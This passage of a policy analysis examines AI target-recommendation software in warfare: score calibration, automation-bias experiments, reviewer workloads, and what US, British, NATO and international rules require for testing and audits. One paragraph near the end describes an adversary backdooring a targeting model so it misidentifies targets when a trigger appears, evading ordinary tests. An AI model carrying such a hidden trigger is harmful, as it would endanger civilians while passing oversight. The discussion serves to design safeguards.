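The study was too small to rule out an effect of the labels. In the clear clips of the first series, participants were right 78.6% of the time with correct labels and 75.9% with incorrect ones. With roughly 100 decisions of each kind, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 percentage points either way, so the researchers could have missed a 10-point gain in accuracy from correct labels. The margin was wider for the blurred clips.

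Participants needed help with some clips. One series included an unusually shaped camera that many people mistook for a rifle. In the clear version, when the label was incorrect, participants made the right decision an estimated 94% of the time if a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% of the time if that person held the camera, according to the model. Most participants felt sure of their decisions even when they were wrong.

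Many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Half of the AI's labels were wrong by design, so ignoring them was reasonable and need not reflect algorithm aversion. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest testing an AI that is right 80% of the time, which would show whether people also ignore labels worth following.

The Australian Army Research Centre warns against concluding too hastily that such tools will make no difference in a real battle. The task also favoured the participants' own judgement, because they could see the person and the object themselves. An officer told that a man's phone calls resemble those of known militants has nothing comparable to look at.

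### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies reproduced a targeting headquarters. In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had a judgement to defend. A targeting officer normally sees the software's recommendation first, and so could rely on it more than the people in the experiments did. A force could test this by asking some officers to judge a file before showing them the score.

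The experiments also contained far more mistakes than a system in use should. Participants who get wrong advice half the time learn to be wary, whereas an officer using a system that is right 99% of the time may approve a hundred sound recommendations before seeing a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes when software makes fewer of them, just as airport security officers find rare threats harder to notice.

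A more accurate system can still let fewer mistakes through, even if its reviewers become less alert. Suppose a system makes 20 mistakes in 100 recommendations and its reviewers catch 12, leaving 8. If a better version makes 4 mistakes and the reviewers catch only 1, 3 remain. But the reviewers now catch 25% of mistakes instead of 60%, so the force should not assume that they provide as much protection as before.

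Fatigue was largely absent from these experiments. The aircraft test took cadets a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session lasted about 20, while a real shift can last many hours and include long stretches of routine work. Participants also didn't have to live with having killed someone, and some of the Australians found the clips too slow and felt no urgency.

Command pressure is harder to simulate. Noah Sylvia, a specialist at RUSI, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. An officer who privately doubts a recommendation may approve it because a superior wants a longer list. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation tells personnel, through its standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation's decisions and not with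 an individual's bias. Experiments that test people one at a time, with no commander present, would miss both problems.

These differences may explain why the Israeli experiments found personnel reluctant to defer to AI, while some officers described approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. A person can be sceptical of software in a survey and still approve its output at work, if the unit's rules permit it and many targets are waiting. One reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. The experiments are good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to AI, but they do not show that any particular unit reviewed its targets carefully.

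### A thousand reviews a day

The table shows the work needed for 1,000 reviews a day. It illustrates the workload and does not describe any campaign.

| Time per review | Total work per day | Reviewers on duty at all times |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1, for less than a quarter of the day |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 |
| 3 hours | 3,000 hours | 125 |

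One person could spend 20 seconds on every recommendation and finish in under six hours. Spending half an hour on each would require about 21 people on duty day and night, which means 63 people working eight-hour shifts, before allowing for breaks and days off.

Responsible Statecraft argues that humans cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. This is too strong as a claim about arithmetic. If reviewers work eight hours a day, half an hour per case requires 63 of them and three hours per case requires 375, and a large armed force could find either number. The argument is more persuasive as a warning about small teams. Twenty people working the same hours would have less than 10 minutes per recommendation, even if they did nothing else.

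The average workload also understates the staff needed at busy times. With 21 reviewers, the schedule has only four spare hours of reviewing time a day, so a small surge would create a backlog. If half of the recommendations arrived within six hours, the force would need 42 reviewers then to spend half an hour on each. Otherwise it would have to delay some decisions or shorten the reviews, probably when the fighting was most intense. If reviewers reject any recommendations, there will also be more reviews than strikes. To approve 1,000 targets while rejecting one recommendation in five, they would have to review 1,250.

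More time helps mainly if the officer uses it to look for new evidence, such as a recent image or a second source. A force could learn how much time its reviewers need by giving them planted cases under different time limits and comparing the share of errors they catch.

### Learning without feedback

People usually learn how far to trust a tool by seeing what happens when they use it. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable. Everyone on deck can see within seconds whether a launch went well, so the navy has a long record to support that trust. An officer reviewing targets, however, may never learn how any of the cases turned out.

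Even a short delay in feedback can make learning difficult. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analysed 26 people playing a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between attack and defence, and made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many to send on the attack, and another how many to keep for defence. Each person played six games and saw a final score after each one.

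Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often failed to identify which decision had caused the failure. They tended to blame one of the two advisers, and their changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. The sample was small and included only video game players. Even so, they received a clear score within minutes, whereas much of the feedback in targeting is slower, less clear or missing.

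The feedback that does arrive can be misleading. In the earlier example of the 80 people attacked, mistaken post-strike reports made the precision look like 90% when it was 75%. Each such mistake would make an officer who learned from the reports more willing to approve the next recommendation.

Unjustified distrust of the software can persist as easily as unjustified trust, because usually nobody investigates the recommendations that officers reject. Two officers could work side by side for a year, one approving nearly everything and the other rejecting half, without either seeing evidence that would change their mind. A random audit could supply some of the missing evidence if officers learned the results for their own cases.

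## Testing rules for human-supervised targeting

An armed force could audit its targeting software voluntarily, but it has little reason to look for its own mistakes, so much depends on what laws and official policies require. A rule can reveal miscalibration only if it requires someone to compare scores with the truth for a fair sample of cases. For this, the force must save the score for every recommendation, including those that officers reject, and must have a way to establish the truth without relying on the software's own data. Most existing and proposed rules instead require testing, record-keeping or human approval in general terms.

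### Why the US directive leaves out recommendation software

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after software changes.

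The directive applies to weapon systems, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It covers these weapons even if their software only points out or ranks possible targets. But it does not cover the same software on a headquarters computer that is not part of a weapon. A program that draws a box around a truck for an armed drone's operator could therefore need tests that it would not need if it did the same for a headquarters analyst. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to a mistaken belief that recommendation software preserves human judgement because it only shapes the decision to use force.

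Extending the directive to recommendation software would help, but not enough to reveal miscalibration in use. Tests before deployment can check calibration only on cases with known answers, so they cannot show whether the scores stay calibrated after civilians flee a town or an enemy builds better decoys.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress sets much of US military policy through an annual defence authorisation act. According to LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, the act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, along with guidelines for buying future ones. Section 1533 assigns this work to a team drawn from several parts of the Pentagon. The framework did not yet exist when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote their memo, so they called for more testing in the meantime.

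A common framework would make it easier to compare models, but the model is only one part of a targeting system. A language model could pass every test of reading comprehension and still repeat an outdated entry from the target database. If the base rate is lower in use than in the test set, as in the earlier screening example, scores that were calibrated in the test will be too high. The assessment could detect such errors only if it covered the final score shown to the officer and used cases from the place where the force operates.

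Section 6602 of the act comes closer to a continuing check. It requires the heads of intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate performance" of the AI they buy or build, including its efficacy and safety, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Agencies that supply target intelligence could use this duty to justify a random audit. But the duty is general, so they could also meet it by counting how many reports the software produces or how often analysts accept its answers.

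### What the House proposed for 2027

In May 2026, a subcommittee of the House of Representatives proposed bringing recommendation software under Pentagon policy. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The new rules would cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". He said that conventional planning has built-in checks because many people with different expertise take part, but that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached a decision.

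Section 1513 would require the Pentagon to:

- sort systems into categories by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequences;
- set requirements for approval, oversight and permitted uses in each category;
- make systems auditable and their outputs traceable;
- match operational testing and human training to the risk;
- review approved systems and uses periodically.

These requirements could support a good calibration check, but the Pentagon would decide almost all the details. It could make a system auditable by storing its logs, without ever auditing them, and its yearly review could consist of rereading the original test report. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the Pentagon would have to tell Congress which systems it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them, but not how often the systems' recommendations were right.

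The provision on changed conditions is also weaker than the subcommittee's summary suggests. The summary refers to requirements for "rapid revalidation", but the provision calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models, data or operational context. These procedures need not include a new test of the system's scores. Including data and context is still useful, because a change in either can ruin calibration even if the software stays the same.

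### Would incident reports reveal miscalibration?

Section 1501 of the same House text would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include events in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or performs much worse than it should. They would also include near misses, in which the system's behaviour could foreseeably have caused serious harm. The programme would protect people who report in good faith and give investigators access to logs. The Pentagon would also send Congress an unclassified annual report, with a classified annex if necessary.

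The near-miss category is useful because it could include recommendations that an officer rejected. If software marks a clinic as a command post and an officer notices in time, investigators could learn from the mistake even though no strike took place. But mistakes that nobody notices won't be reported, such as when a force kills a civilian and records the death as a combatant's.

Counting reports can also make the better system look worse. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 recommendations. The first is wrong 200 times, but its users notice only 5% of the errors and file 10 reports. The second is wrong 100 times, and its users notice 30% of the errors and file 30 reports. The second system makes half as many errors but has three times as many reports. Section 1501 would require the annual report to give the number of incidents but not the number of recommendations, so Congress could not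 calculate even the rate of reported errors.

Vulnerability reports are more promising when outcomes are hidden, because a person can report a weakness without knowing whether it has caused harm. The definition of a vulnerability includes a "systemic issue" in an AI system or related component that could create a safety risk. An analyst who found that many old target entries were out of date might be able to report this before any strike. A central programme could have given an analyst's 2019 note about the Minab building a better chance of reaching someone who could act on it.

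For the most serious incidents and vulnerabilities, section 1501 would require the Pentagon to have a written plan for correcting the problem. Before using the system again, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes in the plan were in place. The official in charge could order a retest to check that the fixes worked, but section 1501 would not require one. If engineers responded to inflated scores by lowering every score by 10 points, an inspector could quickly verify the change, but would need new outcomes to learn whether the scores were now calibrated.

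### Thirty days to deploy a new model

Section 1512, by contrast, would set a goal of making new AI systems available on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. The process would include security reviews, tests against deliberate attacks and a registry that tracks each version's performance. The Pentagon would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate and deploy a system, and report to Congress on its progress towards the 30-day goal.

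This would not automatically permit a new model to recommend targets. The goal covers platforms that serve many parts of the Pentagon, not those built for a single programme or mission. Existing testing requirements would also still apply. However, a targeting system could use a model from a shared platform, and officials who must report delays to Congress would have a reason to keep tests short.

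A full random audit would not fit into 30 days, because the audit of 384 cases described earlier would occupy about 96 people for a month and some outcomes would arrive much later. But a force could keep a bank of cases that investigators have already resolved and run each new model on them within a day to see whether it was worse than the last version on familiar cases. The force could then start a random audit while the model was in limited use.

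### What became of the bill?

A Senate vote to move towards debate on the 2027 bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, when it needed 60, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Democrats were objecting to the war with Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, as Lee reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026).

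The compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026, when it was still an unnumbered draft awaiting introduction in the House. It keeps a section on regional test hubs from the subcommittee's May package but changes a section on budget "certification" to one on budget "guidance". Negotiators could also weaken or remove sections 1501, 1512 and 1513, so their May wording is evidence of what the subcommittee wanted but doesn't establish what will bind the Pentagon.

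### The Senate proposals

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

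The draft's most useful requirement for checking calibration is that systems record the data and logic behind target selection. An auditor could then recover what the software had recommended and why. The records would need to include rejected recommendations and the exact score displayed, since later versions of the software might give the same person a different score. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would miss the same cases as the House's incident reports.

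US Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed more specific rules in a separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June. It would classify target recommendation for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" use of AI. Before the Pentagon could deploy such a system, an official of at least under-secretary rank, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to confirm in writing that it met several requirements. These include realistic testing, legal review, logs that investigators can use, and continuous monitoring after deployment. The Pentagon would also have to document the system's known limitations and the assumptions behind it.

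Documenting assumptions could be particularly valuable. If a file stated that a 90% score assumes half of the candidates are true targets, an officer searching a city would have reason to distrust the score. Monitoring is harder to rely on because the bill does not specify what the Pentagon must monitor. A dashboard that tracks only inputs and scores would satisfy a loose reading of the requirement, but officials could not use it to tell a reliable system from an unreliable one that produced the same data.

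The bill would also require a named person or chain of command to be accountable for each system. That person or chain of command would need the "practical ability" to pause the system, and access to the basis for its recommendations as far as technically feasible. Practical ability requires more than formal authority, because a commander who is allowed to switch off the software but has no other way to find targets during an attack can hardly use that power. The bill therefore also calls for fallback procedures.

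Congress would normally receive a summary of the tests at least 15 days before the first deployment of a new category of system. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could send it up to 48 hours afterwards. The summary might list a system's accuracy as 95% but omit the base rate and the results for different kinds of target, so legislators would have to know to ask for them.

### Who would carry out the tests?

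The Pentagon has been short of people to apply its rules for AI. An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts (45%) in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

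The GAO also found that a council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other tasks, such as writing guidance on generative AI. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing problem and give the council a formal charter. These findings suggest that the Pentagon could struggle to carry out the additional reviews Congress has proposed, but they do not show that any targeting system is inaccurate.

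The Senate committee would give the main testing job to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Freedberg reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's guardrails on military AI. A requirement in law would be harder for one administration to remove than one in a directive.

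### Britain, NATO and international rules

Britain's main policy, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), has a wider scope than the US directive. It applies to military AI in general, so it covers recommendation software even when the software is not part of a weapon. It requires teams to manage a system's risks from design to retirement and makes senior officers responsible for putting the policy into practice. These officers could order a random audit of targeting scores, but the policy's general duty to test and monitor does not require one.

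NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and bought its own version of Maven in 2025. The principles include testing systems within defined uses throughout their life and being able to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. But a miscalibrated system may show no such behaviour, since it can keep producing plausible lists at its usual speed even as the share of civilians on them rises.

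More than 50 states support the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, but it is not legally binding. It covers decision support as well as weapons. It calls for rigorous testing, auditable methods and data, and training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. Even with such training, an officer cannot know how far to trust a particular score if nobody has measured how often recommendations with that score are right.

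A group of government experts has been negotiating rules on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its draft text includes measures to reduce automation bias among operators. But the negotiations concern weapons that can select and engage targets themselves, so recommendation software falls outside the main scope of the talks, as it does under the US directive.

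The ICRC has addressed recommendation software more directly, advising armed forces to use it to support human decisions, not to replace them, and warning that speed and automation bias can undermine the user's judgement. This advice concerns the quality of each decision. A force could follow it by giving officers more time and better evidence, which should improve precision, but the force would still need outcomes to find out whether the scores were calibrated.

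Legal reviews of new weapons are another opportunity to examine targeting software. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, in Article 36, requires states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. States may disagree over whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method". If it is, reviewers could ask for error rates by type of target before approving it. A review before purchase would be based on test cases, but reviewers could make their approval depend on later audits.

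Civilian law is more demanding about disclosing accuracy. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to declare the accuracy of high-risk systems in the instructions for use, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Proposals for stronger human review

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to recommendation software, with more emphasis on human review. A named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon would also conduct legal reviews of such software, set reliability standards for buying it, fund more testing, and train operators and commanders to recognise its failures.

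Under US doctrine, a target passes through four phases from development to execution. If a force attacked 1,000 targets a day and reviewed each one for half an hour in every phase, the reviews would take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts. The extra reviews would be worth the time only if they brought in new evidence. Several people reviewed the Minab building over the years without updating its entry, so another review of the same file might have changed nothing.

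They also want systems to keep a readable record of the reasoning behind each recommendation. This could reveal that a high score depended on a single weak clue. But a record can accurately describe the software's reasoning even if the conclusion is false. For example, it may correctly show that the software flagged a man because he changed address three times in a month, but he may be a refugee.

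Some of the failures that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe would be hard to catch with any testing rule. An enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in most cases but identifies the wrong targets when a particular trigger appears. Tests without the trigger would not reveal the tampering. If the trigger appeared in 1% of cases, even a random audit of 384 cases would include only about four with the trigger. Developers could also unintentionally train software to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. A rule that rewarded high measured precision could encourage this, so testers should also measure how many valid targets the software misses.

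Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The experiments described earlier give some support to this concern, because how much reviewers add depends on the evidence and time they have. A rule that requires approval should therefore also require the force to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

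### The case for lighter testing

Heavy testing can lead to deaths if it delays a tool that would have prevented mistakes. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning needs legislative oversight "at a minimum". He also warned that unnecessary controls could lead to missed opportunities, and that it would be a challenge to loosen restrictions in time as the technology improves.

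The argument is strongest when there is good reason to think the new tool is better, but often the tests are meant to establish that. Suppose a force acts on 100 recommendations a week, and its current software makes 20 errors a week. A new version is equally likely to make 10 or 30. The table shows the total errors over a year, assuming a trial affects no strikes and correctly identifies the better version.

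| Policy | If the new version is better | If it is worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt it at once and never check | 520 | 1,560 | 1,040 |
| Keep the old version | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Run a four-week trial, then choose | 560 | 1,040 | 800 |
| Run a 26-week trial, then choose | 780 | 1,040 | 910 |

Compared with adopting or rejecting the new version without a test, the short trial prevents an average of 240 errors and the long trial only 130. Bender's concern about delay is therefore justified, but it is a reason to test quickly rather than not at all. In this example, investigators could check 60 randomly chosen recommendations from the new version and identify its true error rate more than 95% of the time. At 40 hours per case, this would take 15 people four weeks. Smaller differences would take longer to detect, but a wrong choice between two similar versions would also do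 less harm.

If an audit takes six months and the force replaces its targeting software every four, each result will describe a version no longer in use. Repeating the full audit after every update would waste effort, so the force could instead check cases on which the old and new versions disagree, while continuing a smaller random audit of whichever version is in use.

Rules can also loosen automatically as evidence accumulates. For example, a policy could at first require two independent sources for every recommendation, then allow one for vehicles in open country once an audit shows precision of at least 95%, while still requiring two for vehicles under trees. This would meet Bender's demand for flexibility without assuming that success in easy cases carries over to hard ones.

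### What the texts state and leave open

The table compares four texts. "Open" means that officials could follow the text without taking the step in question.

| Safeguard | Directive 3000.09 (weapons only) | House sections 1501, 1512 and 1513, May text | Gillibrand bill | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by subgroup | Open | Open | Open; the Pentagon must document known limitations | Open; states should reduce unintended bias |
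| Retesting after change | Stated for software changes | Partly stated: periodic review, and procedures for fielding changed systems | Partly stated: continuous monitoring | Partly stated: testing throughout a system's life |
| Testing person and system together | Partly stated: realistic operational tests | Partly stated: operational tests and human training | Partly stated: realistic operational tests and training | Open; states should train users |
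| Random audit | Open | Open; systems must be auditable | Open; logs must support investigations | Open; methods and data should be auditable |
| Independent access to cases | Open | Open; Congress receives reports | Open; Congress receives a summary of tests | Open |
| Conditions for suspension | Open; no limit on miscalibration | Partly stated: fixes must be in place after the most serious incidents | Partly stated: a person must be able to pause the system | Partly stated: states should be able to deactivate a system |

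None of the four would require a random audit, the safeguard best able to reveal miscalibration when outcomes are hidden. The House text and the Gillibrand bill would make such an audit easier by requiring systems to be auditable or to keep logs. An amendment could require random audits of the kind described earlier, with separate results for important groups and access to the files for an inspector general.

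The rules for suspending use of a score also need a numerical threshold. Suppose a policy requires recommendations with a score of 90% to have a precision of at least 80% in every major group. Auditors check 100 such recommendations in cities and find that 65 were right. The 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 74%, which is entirely below the standard, so the force should stop relying on that score in cities. Of 100 such recommendations for vehicles under cover, 75 were right, giving an interval of about 67% to 83%. Because this interval includes 80%, it is unclear whether the group meets the standard, and the policy must state in advance what officers should do while auditors check more cases. Requiring a second, independent source during that time would let the force continue to act without treating the score as reliable.
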